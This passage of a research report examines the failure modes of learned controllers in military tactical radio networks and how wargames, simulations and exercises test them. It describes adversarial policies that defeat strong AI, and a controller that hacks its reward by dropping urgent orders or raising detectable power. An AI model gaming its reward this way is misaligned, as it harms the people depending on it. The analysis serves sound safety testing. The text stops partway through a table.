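In this example, a radio with 16 channels trains against a jammer that always attacks the last channel used. The table shows the chance of a hit on each hop for three policies, against that jammer and two others.

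| Radio's policy | Jammer attacks the last channel used | Jammer attacks one of the other 15 at random | Jammer has learned the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks any channel at random | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Picks at random but never repeats | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Always moves one channel up | 0% | 6.7% | 100% |

Training would reject uniform random hopping, because the training jammer hits it once in 16 hops. It would not favor either of the other two policies, since both score perfectly. They also do equally well against the jammer that guesses among the other 15 channels. They perform differently only against an enemy who looks for a pattern, when one is almost as good as random hopping and the other is useless.

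The last column follows from a general rule. A jammer that knows the policy and can attack one channel at a time picks the channel most likely to be used next, given everything it has observed. Its chance of a hit equals that channel's probability, which can't be lower than 1/16. Never using the same channel twice in a row raises the chance only to 1/15, so a small bias does little harm. After a handful of hops, an observer could be confident of a pattern as simple as moving up one channel each time, because five correct predictions in a row would happen by luck only about once in a million tries. A neural network's patterns would usually be subtler and take longer to find.

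The best-known evidence that strong learned policies have such weaknesses comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. Although the opponents did not play Go well, they won more than 97% of their games by leading KataGo into serious blunders, a weakness that its average strength had not revealed. The same approach worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

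The comparison with radio is inexact because Go has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, while a jammer has a partial view and can't replay a battle thousands of times. These limits help protect a radio network, but much of that protection would be lost if every radio carried the same policy and the enemy captured one, because the enemy could then study it at leisure. The Go attack also transferred to other programs, which suggests that keeping one's own policy secret may not be enough.

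Training the controller against the attacks that beat it may not remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues report that the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained this way. Adding some randomness afterwards doesn't help much either. If the radio that always moves one channel up made half its hops at random, a jammer that had learned the pattern would still hit it 53% of the time. With nine hops in ten at random, the figure would fall to about 16%, but the radio would be following its learned policy on only one hop in ten.

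It's better to limit predictability from the start, as Chen and Zhou do by capping the chance that the jammer hits the signal. Their mathematical results for the learned controller assume that the jammer doesn't anticipate the radio's current choice. Like random hopping, this defence fails against a jammer that follows the signal within the same hop, and Liu and colleagues cite work in which jammers detect a radar's frequency within tens of nanoseconds. Distance gives the radio some protection, because the interference arrives at least ten microseconds late if the path through the jammer is three kilometres longer than the direct one. A cap on predictability seems a good defence against slower enemies, provided that tests include an enemy who also learns.

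### A reward that leaves out what matters

A controller can also do what its designers trained it to do and still fail the unit that depends on it. Suppose a commander sends an order of 8 kilobits, about 1,000 characters of text, over a link that carries one megabit per second, or 60,000 kilobits per minute. If the reward counts bits delivered, losing the order lowers that minute's reward by 0.013%. Ordinary variation in traffic would hide a loss of that size.

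A controller rewarded for the number of bits it delivers may earn more by losing an order than by delivering it. Suppose the order has to cross three hops on a shared channel, while a drone's video goes to a neighbour one hop away. Sending the order occupies the channel for 24 milliseconds and earns 8 kilobits of reward. Sending video for the same 24 milliseconds earns 24 kilobits. A controller that maximises bits delivered will therefore send the video first, and will never send the order if the video doesn't stop.

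Designers can fix this example by giving each bit of an order more than three times the weight of a bit of video. An order that crosses five hops would need a weight above five. A single large weight would work for both, but the controller would then also put a routine order ahead of video that shows an ambush. The right weight depends on the content of the message and the state of the operation, and somebody has to supply that information. If senders can mark their own messages as urgent, many will do so every time, and the weights will no longer separate urgent messages from routine ones.

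Belter and Głąbowski list "reward hacking", in which software raises its score in ways its designers did not intend, as a problem still relevant to AI-run networks. The hoarding modes that teams built for the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge show how a scoring system can encourage such behaviour.

Transmit power is a harder case than lost orders, because the harm may not show up in the data at all. In open space, a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so four times the power doubles the distance at which an enemy can detect the radio and quadruples the area where detection is possible. Near the ground, signals often weaken faster, closer to the fourth power of the distance, in which case the detection distance grows by about 41% and the area doubles. If the extra power raises delivery from 90% to 99% of packets, a reward based only on delivery goes up by a tenth, with no deduction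 for the larger detection area.

Sagduyu and colleagues' controller learned to keep its power down, but only because the simulated jammer reacted at once and the radio lost data. An enemy who only listens produces no such feedback. The reward stays high until the enemy shells the radio's position, and if the radio is destroyed, its controller can't learn from the attack. So the designers have to add a penalty for exposure to the reward by hand, and the right size for it depends on where the enemy's receivers are, which the unit often doesn't know.

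Designers can, however, put some safeguards outside the reward, such as a fixed ceiling on power, a switch that lets a commander silence the radio, and a share of the link reserved for orders. Reserving 1% of the one-megabit link would leave 10 kilobits per second, enough to move the order across all three hops in 2.4 seconds. Giving up that capacity is a small loss compared with losing an order. These safeguards are a convincing answer to the harms that designers thought of, but they don't help with the ones designers missed, and the controller may learn to cause those harms if doing so raises its reward.

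### Controllers that are sound alone and conflict together

The six kinds of decision in a tactical network could easily be split among six programs from different suppliers, each of which might pass its own tests. Belter and Głąbowski argue in their September 2026 review that passing these tests is little evidence of how the programs will behave together, because each program changes the conditions in which the others work.

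They give an example from a civilian mobile network. An energy controller decides to switch off one of the radio carriers because traffic is low and the remaining capacity is enough. Before the change takes effect, another controller predicts a rise in demand and requests more capacity. If both go ahead, the network loses a carrier just as the traffic arrives. Neither controller has made an error by its own standard, but the energy controller's decision was out of date by the time it took effect.

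The example is an illustration, and Belter and Głąbowski ran no experiments, but they cite research on O-RAN in which independently developed radio applications (called xApps) affected the same settings and made the network perform worse. Existing safeguards mostly follow fixed rules. Some block one of the conflicting actions, and others undo a change after performance has dropped.

Two controllers in a military network could repeatedly undo each other's changes. Suppose a power controller reduces the transmit power of busy relays, because a relay that transmits a lot is easier to locate. When it turns down one relay, the link through that relay gets worse, so a routing controller moves the traffic to another. The power controller then turns down the second relay, which is now busy, and restores the first. The traffic moves back, and the cycle repeats. Packets are lost at every change, yet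 each decision looks sensible in the log of the controller that made it.

The number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of controllers. *N* controllers form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so six controllers form 15. If each of 20 radios ran its own six, there would be 120 controllers and 7,140 pairs. Most pairs would never interact, but someone has to find out which ones do.

Hand-written controllers can also clash, as the old warning about routing loops shows. Learning makes the problem worse because nobody can read the policies to look for a clash, and because, if several controllers keep learning, each one's environment changes whenever another changes its policy. Training a single controller for everything would avoid clashes, but it would have to choose among an enormous number of combined actions.

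Belter and Głąbowski propose storing each decision with the conditions it depends on, and checking those conditions again just before the change takes effect. Since nobody can extract such conditions directly from a neural network, the software would derive them from outside information, such as the operator's limits and the state of the network at the time of the decision. In the example, the check would find that demand was about to rise and would reduce the carrier's power instead of switching it off.

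This seems a sensible approach where there is time for it. The fast loops in O-RAN run in 10 milliseconds to a second, and the check has only the time left after the controller has chosen an action and the network has applied it. If those two steps take 60 and 25 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond loop, the check has 15. It also needs current information about other nodes, which in a tactical network has to travel over the same broken links. The proposal also leaves open what to do when two controllers matter equally. An army could settle some of these cases in advance, for example by ruling that staying hidden always comes before throughput, but that takes away some of the freedom that made the learned controllers attractive.

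### Identical software that fails everywhere at once

Suppose each of 20 radios has a 1% chance of failing during a mission, so that an average of 0.2 radios fail per mission. If the failures are independent, at most one radio fails in nearly every mission, and the network routes around it. If all the radios share a flaw and meet its trigger at the same time, the average is still 0.2, but all 20 fail together in one mission in a hundred. A test that reports only the average failure rate per radio would give the same result for both networks.

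Something similar happened on 27 October 1980 to the ARPANET, the American defence department's research network and a forerunner of the internet. For several hours, almost none of its nodes could communicate reliably with any other. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) explains how a small hardware fault spread to the whole network through software that was following its rules.

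Each node regularly sent all the others a report on its own links. Each report carried a number from 0 to 63 so that nodes could discard old reports and pass on new ones. After 63 the numbers began again at 0, so a higher number did not always mean a newer report. Roughly, a report counted as newer than another if its number was up to 32 steps ahead, counting from 63 on to 0. Rosen concludes that a faulty node probably dropped bits from its stored copy of report 44 and sent it out again as number 40 and then as number 8. Under this rule, 44 was newer than 40, 40 was newer than 8, and 8 was newer than 44.

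So every node kept treating the three reports as new and passing them on, which took up most of its processing time and memory. The nodes no longer had room to receive the short messages neighbours send to confirm that a line works, so they declared working lines dead. Restarting a single node didn't help, because its neighbours sent it the same three reports again.

Protection against such errors had gaps. The software checked reports for errors in transit but did not check the stored copies often enough. The hardware could detect a dropped bit, but the engineers had turned that check off because most of its alarms were false and every alarm stopped the node until someone came to restart it.

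Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 followed a similar course in a much larger system. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added a new check two weeks earlier to the program that approves requests to Google's services, and the new code did not handle errors properly. The flaw did no harm until a policy record with blank fields entered the database. The system copied the record around the world within seconds, and the program crashed in every region. Engineers identified the cause within about ten minutes, but one large region took more than two and a half hours to recover because all the copies of the program restarted together and overloaded the database they needed.

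Both outages involved programs written by people, not learned policies, and other people could read the code and find the flaw. The two cases show that many copies of one program can fail together when the network itself delivers the trigger, not that learning is dangerous. An army that loaded one frozen policy into every radio would be in the same position. It would be worse off in one respect, because the bad records of 1980 and 2025 were accidents, while a jammer can affect many radios at once on purpose and repeat whatever worked.

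An army could give different radios different policies, so that one trigger wouldn't defeat them all. This would require much more testing and create new chances for conflict between controllers. The protection may also be weaker than expected, since policies trained in the same simulator can share a weakness, as the different Go programs did. Releasing new software to a few units first would take less work and catch many ordinary faults, but not a fault that appears only under an attack the enemy is saving for later.

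### Faults that nobody can explain in time

A learned controller that fails less often than a hand-written protocol can still cause more downtime if it takes longer to repair. Suppose the learned controller fails once every 100 hours of operation and takes five hours to repair, while the hand-written protocol fails twice as often but takes one hour. The learned network works 100 hours in every 105, or 95.2% of the time. The hand-written one works 50 hours in every 51, or 98.0%.

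Rosen reports that the ARPANET engineers took no more than an hour to work out how to restore the network. They needed several more hours to regain control of the nodes, because most nodes had no staff and the engineers could reach them only through the network that had failed. They diagnosed the fault quickly because they had copies of the nodes' memory, in which the numbers 8, 40 and 44 kept repeating, and a written rule that explained why those numbers would circulate forever.

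With a learned policy, the equivalent evidence would be a log of inputs and outputs and a large table of numerical weights. Engineers could replay the log in a laboratory and find which inputs produced the bad decisions, but they might not find out why, or which other inputs would do the same. A signals officer in the field probably wouldn't have the laboratory or the time to do this.

In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) raise the same concern about larger-scale decisions. They expect people to be reluctant to trust systems whose decisions are opaque and unintuitive, and say this may confine reinforcement learning to tasks that people already perform and can evaluate. They also warn that the defence department lacks specialists and has trouble keeping those it trains, which affects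 how fast anyone could repair a learned controller.

Bunch and colleagues write about command at the operational level, where a long process leads to a few weighty decisions by a commander, rather than about radios. The difference partly favors a learned network controller, because choosing a relay is a narrow task and they recommend that the department start with narrow applications to smaller problems. But it also adds a risk, since a commander can take an hour to question a doubtful plan, while a radio may forward a hundred packets before anyone notices that something is wrong.

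Engineers can, however, repair a system that they don't yet understand. Rosen's colleagues restored the ARPANET before they knew how three reports from one node could exist at the same time. They had noticed that all the bad reports came from node 50, which was out of service anyway, so they told the other nodes to ignore that node. A unit with a misbehaving learned controller could go back to its hand-written protocol and leave the explanation for later. This makes opacity much less serious, provided that the fault is detected, which is the job of runtime assurance, and that switching back doesn't depend on the failed network. Each radio could, for instance, return to the old protocol by itself after ten minutes without contact with headquarters.

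### Whether the alternative fails less

Networks without learned controllers also fail. Staff can assign the wrong frequency, a fixed plan can't adapt to a jammer, and a hand-written protocol may not cover a case its author never considered. Barajas and colleagues cite estimates that electronic warfare has caused the loss of around 10,000 drones a month in the war between Russia and Ukraine, mostly through jamming and false satellite-navigation signals. That figure doesn't show how the drones' radio links were configured, or how many drones a better controller would have saved. But losses on that scale make it hard to treat present methods as a safe default.

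The six failure modes alone don't settle whether to use a learned controller. Hand-written software also suffers from poor coverage of unusual conditions, conflicts between programs and identical flaws in every node. Learning adds behaviour that nobody chose, a tendency to exploit gaps in the reward, and faults that are harder to explain. Nobody has measured the failure rates of learned and hand-written controllers side by side, so it isn't known whether these added risks outweigh the gains.

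A useful comparison would give three networks the same radios, terrain and missions. Experienced signals staff would run the first from a fixed plan, changing it as they saw fit. A good hand-written protocol would run the second, with random hopping where it suits, and a learned controller would run the third. The red side, the people or software playing the enemy, would get equal time to study each network and could change its methods between runs. The score would measure how many urgent messages arrived on time, how often the red side located a transmitter, and how long each network took to recover, with the worst runs reported separately from the average.

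If the learned controller did better than the protocol on urgent messages, gave away no more positions and did no worse in its worst runs, the objections in this section would be much weaker. If it did better on average but the whole network went down in a few runs, it would be best used as a backup for networks that are already failing.

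## How wargames, simulations and emulators are used before deployment

An army can run much of that comparison before fighting starts, using five kinds of test. The tests differ in which parts are real, which are modelled and who makes the decisions.

| Test | What is real | What is modelled | Who decides | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Usually the controller's own software | Radios, terrain, traffic and jammers | The controller, and a red side in software | How often do messages get through under these assumptions? |
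| Emulation | Radios or network software | The air between the radios | The controller, and a red side in software | Does the controller still work with real equipment and real delays? |
| Network digital twin | Data from one live network | A copy of that network, updated from the data | Staff or software trying out a change | What would this change do to this network now? |
| Wargame | The players' decisions | The war, including the network | Opposing players | What will each side do with the controller, and about it? |
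| Field exercise | Soldiers, radios and terrain | Enemy fire, and usually part of the jamming | Commanders and soldiers | Does it work for this unit in this place? |

Simulation usually comes first because reinforcement learning needs so many trials. A single radio sending a 1,000-byte packet over a one-megabit-per-second link for each of DeepCQ+'s 50 million training steps would transmit continuously for more than four and a half days, and designers rarely train only one version. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, list what a simulator needs. The learning software must be able to read the state and send back actions, and the simulator must run faster than real time and on several computers at once. Conditions should vary at random so that the policy doesn't fit only one case, and terrain, weapons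 and communications should be realistic. The group, from the U.S. Army's research laboratory, found no simulator with all these features and instead adapted the commercial game *StarCraft II* and a military simulator called OpSim. Part of the difficulty is that added realism slows a simulator down, since a more detailed model of radio waves takes longer to compute.

An emulator runs in real time because its radios take as long to transmit in a laboratory as they do in the field. The best-known example is Colosseum, which DARPA built for the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge. It has 128 programmable radios, each with two antenna connections, that transmit into cables instead of the air. Processors calculate how distance, obstacles and reflections would change each signal on its way to each receiver, then add up what every receiver would pick up. The 256 connections give 256 × 256 = 65,536 paths.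 Researchers can therefore test real radios running their real software, including any errors they make, among simulated hills and buildings that can be altered or replayed.

During the competition, each radio also operated among rival teams' radios, so nobody could tune a design to one known set of neighbours. But the matches ran without people, so they couldn't show how a unit would use such a radio or when a commander would switch it off.

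A network digital twin is a model of a particular network that is kept up to date with data from it. Staff can try a new frequency plan on the twin before they apply it to the radios. In a tactical network, these updates use limited link capacity. If 12 radios each send a 2-kilobit status report every ten seconds, the reports take up 2.4 kilobits per second, or 15% of a 16-kilobit-per-second link, before any relaying. Jamming also cuts off the reports, so the twin becomes outdated when staff most need it.

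Wargames are used to study decisions, and simulations to compute consequences. A simulation can calculate that an order will reach a company two minutes late, but in a wargame a player decides whether the company commander waits for it or attacks without it. Goecks and colleagues instead define a wargame as a largely manual game and a simulator as a fully automated program. That distinction worked well enough while only people could play, but software now fills some of the players' roles. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, describes planned games in which American service members face an AI-controlled opponent, with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Such a tournament is still a wargame by the first definition, because people have to decide how to respond to an opponent's choices.

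A wargame becomes a simulation once a program makes all the players' choices by fixed rules. Chretien (2026), in *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?*, turned his own board game about military supply into such a program and ran it a thousand times. The program can show how often supplies run out, but not how a worried quartermaster would respond. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* reports that William Marcellino fears the distinction between wargames and simulations is disappearing as AI enters the field. His worry seems justified for learned controllers, because a thousand automated runs can look like stronger evidence than six games with people, even when the question is about the people.

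Field exercises are the most realistic form of testing and the least often repeated. The U.S. Army (2026) planned to validate its new command-and-control system at the National Training Center in July 2026, in an exercise pitting a whole division against an opposing force. According to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, that exercise ran at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July. An army can hold few exercises of this size, and it can't let the opposing force jam as hard as a real enemy would if that would disrupt nearby aircraft and civilian networks.

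### A wargame for one controller

Suppose a battalion has to cross a river under jamming. It has 12 radios, one of them on a drone that relays for the others, and a satellite terminal at headquarters. The radios use a hand-written protocol, but a supplier offers a frozen learned controller that would set their channels, power and routes.

The designers should begin with the decision that the game is meant to inform. Here, that is whether the battalion commander should let the controller run the network during the crossing, with a signals officer on the loop who can switch back to the protocol. "Is the controller safe?" is too vague to settle with a game. The designers should also fix the pass mark before anyone plays, because afterwards they'll be tempted to choose one that the controller has already met. In this case, at least 95% of urgent orders must arrive within a minute, and the enemy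 must not locate more transmitters than it does under the protocol.

The scenario covers four hours in 24 turns of ten minutes. It must include decisions that depend on the network, such as when to start crossing, whether to call for artillery and when to pull back. People who did not design the controller should write the scenario, since designers tend to think of problems they have already solved.

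Wargame players can deal with ten minutes at a time, but the controller makes a choice for every packet. In ten minutes, a one-megabit-per-second link can carry 75,000 packets of 1,000 bytes, too many for an umpire to work through by hand. So the players commit to their moves, a simulation runs ten minutes of traffic with the real controller inside it, and the players see the results. An emulator could replace the simulation, but the players would have to wait the full ten minutes every turn.

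In turn 8, the red side moves a jammer to a hill above the river. The controller shifts most traffic to the satellite, where drone video fills the queue, and an order for one company to hold its position arrives 140 seconds after headquarters sent it. By then the company has started to cross the river. The signals officer's screen shows that 97% of packets are getting through, so she leaves the controller in charge. The simulation alone would have revealed the late order, but a human player was needed to show that the reassuring packet figure would keep the officer from switching back. That finding might lead the army to change the screen rather than the controller.

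The controller under test should be the exact version the army would field, with the same inputs, computing power and display. If it keeps learning during use, the designers would also have to save a copy before each game and restore it afterwards. Otherwise, the last group of players would face a different controller from the first.

The order in which players use the controller and the protocol could also bias the comparison between them. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes an experiment in which battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with prototype software. Changing the scenario stops players from reusing remembered answers, but if everyone uses the new tool second, practice could account for some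 of the improvement. In the river game, half the groups should therefore start with the controller and half with the protocol.

### Who plays the enemy

A scripted red side follows a written plan, for example "jam the busiest channel for two minutes, then move". Its great advantage is that testers can run exactly the same attack against the controller and the protocol. But the controller's designers may know the script, and a controller can do well by being tuned to that one enemy.

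A trained red side learns by trial and error which attacks do the most damage. It can try far more attacks than a person could, and it may find weaknesses that nobody thought to look for, as the opponents trained against the Go program did. DARPA's *SCEPTER* programme, which pursues a similar idea for military planning, is developing software that searches for surprising courses of action at machine speed, with trusted simulations to evaluate them. A trained opponent may also exploit an error in the simulator, for instance by jamming through a hill that should block the signal, so somebody has to check that its best attacks are physically possible.

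Human players can use tactics that aren't in the model. A former electronic-warfare officer might study the network for an hour without attacking it, or send a false order instead of blocking a real one. But people are slow and don't play the same way twice.

A language model can read doctrine and respond in words to moves that a script doesn't cover. *Red Kraken*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes a tabletop exercise about a crisis over Taiwan. Members of two congressional committees played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. It's an open question how closely such a player resembles a real government, but for the river game, the model would be cheap enough to play against every group.

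The wargame's designers can combine human, scripted and trained red sides. People could play the red side in six games, and the designers could turn the players' two best attacks into scripts. A trained red side could then look for the timing that makes those attacks most damaging. Most of the games should use a red side that the controller's supplier has never seen.

### Umpires, scores and repeated runs

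Umpires decide the outcome of events that the model leaves out. For example, if the red side locates the headquarters transmitter, an umpire rules whether shells arrive before the headquarters moves. These rulings can easily favor one side unintentionally, so the umpires shouldn't know whether the controller or the protocol is running.

The main measure in the river game is the share of urgent orders that arrive within a minute. Each system plays six games, with 20 urgent orders in each. Suppose the protocol delivers 102 of its 120 orders on time, or 85%, and the controller delivers 114, or 95%. The controller meets its target for urgent orders. But all six of its late orders came in the same game, where it delivered only 14 of 20 on time, while the protocol had three late orders in every game. A commander who can work around a few late orders but not a sudden breakdown in communications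 might reasonably prefer the protocol. The score sheet should therefore list each game separately and show how long the signals officer took to notice a problem.

Six games are also too few to find rare failures. If the controller collapses in one game out of 50, the chance that six games show no collapse is 0.98⁶, or about 89%. The designers can record the red side's moves and replay them in 1,000 simulated runs with different traffic and weather, which would almost certainly reveal a collapse that common. But a recorded enemy can't react. When the controller leaves a channel, the recorded jammer keeps attacking the old one, which makes the controller look better than it should. A trained red side that can respond is a better opponent for these runs, if the army can afford to build one.

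The logs should record the software versions, the random seed, everything the controller observed and did, and every umpire ruling, so that an engineer can replay any moment. They should also record what the players believed at each turn. Without the officer's note that "the network looks fine", the log of turn 8 would show a late order and an idle switch, and nobody could tell whether she had missed the problem or accepted it.

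### The CAGE challenges

Since 2021, public competitions called the CAGE challenges have tested automatic network defence in simulation. TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, organises them. Teams using reinforcement learning did very well in the first challenge (August 2021 to February 2022) and the second (April to July 2022). The third (September 2022 to February 2023) came closer to a tactical network, because teams had to defend a swarm of drones that relayed messages for people on the ground.

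Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2023) describe its rules in *Canaries and Whistles*. Eighteen drones move at random over a square 100 units wide, and each can communicate with others within 30 units. Every drone carries malware that was hidden in it at the factory. At each of the 500 steps in a run, the malware has a 5% chance of activating on some drone and taking it over. It may then infect neighbours, flood a drone with traffic, block messages or quietly intercept them, switching between six strategies at random. The defending software on each healthy drone can remove an early infection from itself, try to retake another drone, or block and unblock traffic. It observes only its own surroundings, but it can broadcast 16 bits to its neighbours at every step.

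The score falls by one for each message that fails or that the malware intercepts. A perfect run scores 0 and a run in which every message fails scores −9,000. Some messages fail even without malware because the drones move out of reach. To measure this, Hicks and colleagues ran the simulation without the malware and got an average score of −355. With the malware active and no defence, the average was −8,292. The last column below shows how much of the gap between those two averages each defence closed.

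| Defence | Average score over 1,000 runs | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, each drone only cleans itself | −7,397 | 11% |
| Learned, standard inputs | −7,618 | 8% |
| Learned, with messages between drones | −6,745 | 19% |
| Hand-written Canary protocol | −1,578 | 85% |
| Mixed team, 7 Canary and 11 learned | −1,488 | 86% |

In the Canary protocol, every healthy drone broadcasts its number at each step. When malware takes over a drone, its broadcasts stop, and its neighbours treat the silence as an alarm. They pass on the missing drone's number and try to block or retake the drone. Two drone numbers and a marker fit into 11 of the 16 available bits. The protocol led the provisional rankings in July 2023.

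The learned defenders did badly at first partly because of what they could observe. A drone that has just gone silent looks the same as one that was never there unless the software keeps a record of the previous step, which the standard inputs did not include. Hicks and colleagues added that record. They also started training with a single learner among 17 Canary drones, then gradually replaced more of the Canary drones with learners. Finally, they stopped penalising the learners for messages that no defence could have delivered. They count this last change as an improvement, but their own comparison is less clear, since the average score fell slightly, from −6,771 to −6,884, while the results varied less from run to run.

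If tested only against the organisers' basic strategies, the learned defenders that exchanged messages would have looked like the best choice. The mixed team's 90-point lead over the pure Canary team shows why many runs are needed, since scores in single runs varied by several hundred points. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of the difference is about 32 points, so the lead is probably real, though choosing the best of many possible mixtures inflates it slightly. With ten runs, the standard error would have been about 320 points, too large to tell the two teams apart.

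The simulated malware followed a script and didn't learn from its opponents. An enemy who knew the Canary protocol could let a captured drone keep broadcasting its number, so its neighbours would hear no interruption. Hicks and colleagues expect attackers to turn the protocol against its users and suggest training against opponents who do. The contest also covered only infected drones, not the choice of routes or frequencies, because the simulator always sent messages along the shortest available path.

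### RAND's robotic vehicles

The CAGE challenges had no human players, but a RAND wargame did. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes how RAND changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game to include armed robotic vehicles, some remotely controlled and some fully autonomous. Other vehicles had AI that gave their crews a better picture of the battlefield. The new rules also covered the systems' weaknesses, including vulnerability to jamming. American and Russian companies then fought a baseline game and a game with the new systems.

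The players found that remotely operated vehicles had clear disadvantages compared with autonomous or crewed ones, and that an opponent could easily exploit these disadvantages. They used the robotic vehicles for armed reconnaissance and often openly as bait. During both games, players discussed what the machines could and couldn't do and changed how they used them as a result. A simulation would have included the use as bait only if somebody had already thought of it and programmed it in.

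Two games are too few to show how often either side would win. Some findings may also follow from the rules, since a remotely operated vehicle depends on its radio link and the researchers had decided how vulnerable the systems would be to jamming. Tarraf and colleagues claim only that such games bring soldiers and engineers together and help them write realistic requirements. This seems the most useful lesson for developing a network controller. Before training begins, soldiers who have lost a game because an order arrived late can tell engineers which messages the reward should give more weight to.

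### The Army's AI tabletop exercise

The U.S. Army held its half-day AI Table Top Exercise 2.0 at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, according to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The exercise dealt with defending Army networks against cyberattack, not with controlling radios. The first exercise, in September 2025, brought together about 15 chief executives and led to projects on AI for front-line units, budgeting and supply.

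The scenario was set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war against American military networks. The enemy used AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences faster than people could respond. Executives from 14 technology firms had to propose existing tools that could help. The Army also asked them how to protect networks that mix old and new equipment. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) names 12 of the firms, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the other two asked to stay anonymous. Officials told Axios that the group also discussed how to lure and manipulate an enemy's AI agents, and which defensive processes the Army could eventually automate completely.

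The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, designed the exercise for the Army as a seminar. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that each executive suggested how to handle the conflict, then took questions from officers and officials. The exercise did not simulate attacks and defences in detail. If the half day lasted four hours without breaks, each firm had about 17 minutes, including questions.

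A seminar like this can help collect ideas and expose gaps in the rules, and the Army seems to have used it that way. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, left with 19 points to follow up, none of which was a product. The exercise couldn't establish whether AI agents would defend a network better than people, because it assumed from the start that the attacks were too fast for human defenders and didn't require any software to defend a network. Many of the firms taking part also sell the kind of tool under discussion.

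Its most important result was a question about authority, which Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal adviser on cyber matters, put to reporters two days later: "Should the degree of human involvement vary based on the situation we're in?" He suggested that the Army might accept more risk during heavy wartime attacks than in peacetime. Eubank told his staff to work out what such a "risk continuum" would look like. An agent would have more freedom to act as the danger of waiting for a person increased. In peacetime, for instance, it might only recommend cutting off an infected computer, while under heavy attack it might cut the computer off and report afterwards.

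The idea would apply readily to radio networks. In the river crossing, the controller might need approval to change the frequency plan while the battalion is assembling, but not once the jamming starts. Somebody would have to decide what counts as heavy jamming, who moves the battalion along the continuum, and who moves it back. An enemy who knew the threshold could jam just enough to cross it, and so choose when the software takes charge. The published accounts describe the continuum as work that Eubank's staff had begun, and give no levels or thresholds.

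To move faster on the tools themselves, the Army planned to buy some that industry already had and test them with two cyber defence units in trials of 30 to 90 days. Those trials could produce the performance evidence that the seminar could not, provided the Army compares the tools with its present defences under the same attacks.

### Ender's Foundry

The Pentagon also wants better simulations in general. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the American defence department now calls itself, ordered seven AI projects as part of a wider strategy. One of them, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up the development of simulations that use AI, and of "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops", so that American forces stay ahead of enemies that have AI. The order describes the project in one sentence and does not define the loops. Presumably, results from the field are used to correct the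 simulation, and the corrected simulation is used to improve the next version of the software.

For the river crossing, such a loop might begin with a field exercise in which the relay drone's signal fades behind trees that were missing from the simulation. Engineers would add the trees, find that the controller relies too much on the drone, retrain the controller and send the new version back to the battalion. The benefit could be large, but each new version would need its own tests, because retraining can change behaviour that the exercise did not test.

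Breaking Defense notes that the project's name comes from Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*. RealClearPolicy's *AI in an Age of Humanity* (2026) connects the project with the novel's plot, in which a boy believes he is practising on a simulator until he learns that he has been commanding ships in a real war.

Officials have added few details about Ender's Foundry since January. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), an interview with one of the officials in charge, describes it as a way to speed up simulation and testing with AI. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, gave the fullest description in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a congressional subcommittee in May. He calls the project an advanced simulation environment for improving how people and machines work together and for developing new tactics. It draws on data from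 live exercises, in partnership with DARPA.

The January order required monthly progress reports to senior officials and a first demonstration by a user within six months (by 9 July 2026). The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs the project, and in September its website still carried only the original sentence about it. Neither the website nor Stanley's statement mentions a demonstration, a contract or a budget for the project, though the department may have held a demonstration without announcing it. The published descriptions don't mention radio networks either, so it isn't known whether anyone plans to use Ender's Foundry to test a learned network controller.

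## What a passed simulation does and does not show

Suppose the learned controller meets both pass marks for the river crossing in 1,000 simulated runs. To conclude that the controller is safe to field, the battalion has to assume five more things:

1. The simulator reproduces what matters.
2. The scenarios cover the war that comes.
3. The red side plays as well as a real enemy.
4. There were enough runs.
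5. The controller behaves in use as it did in the test.

The conclusion is less certain than any one of these assumptions. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. If any assumption is false, passing the test is poor evidence that the controller is safe, though it may still be safe.

### Errors in the simulator

A large randomised trial from 2019 shows how far simulated and real results can differ, though it dealt with video streaming rather than radio. Stanford researchers ran Puffer, a public website that showed live television. A program on the server chose the picture quality for each piece of video, which lasted about two seconds. If the quality was too high, the video stalled while the viewer's computer waited for data. Puffer assigned each session at random to one of several such programs, and viewers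 didn't know which one they had.

Yan, Ayers and colleagues report in *Learning in situ* (2020) that the site streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 users in about a year. The main comparison covered five programs and 13.1 years of video.

| Program | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality (decibels, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Hand-written planner, with a predictor trained on Puffer's own data | 0.13% | 16.64 |
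| MPC-HM | Hand-written planner and predictor | 0.22% | 16.61 |
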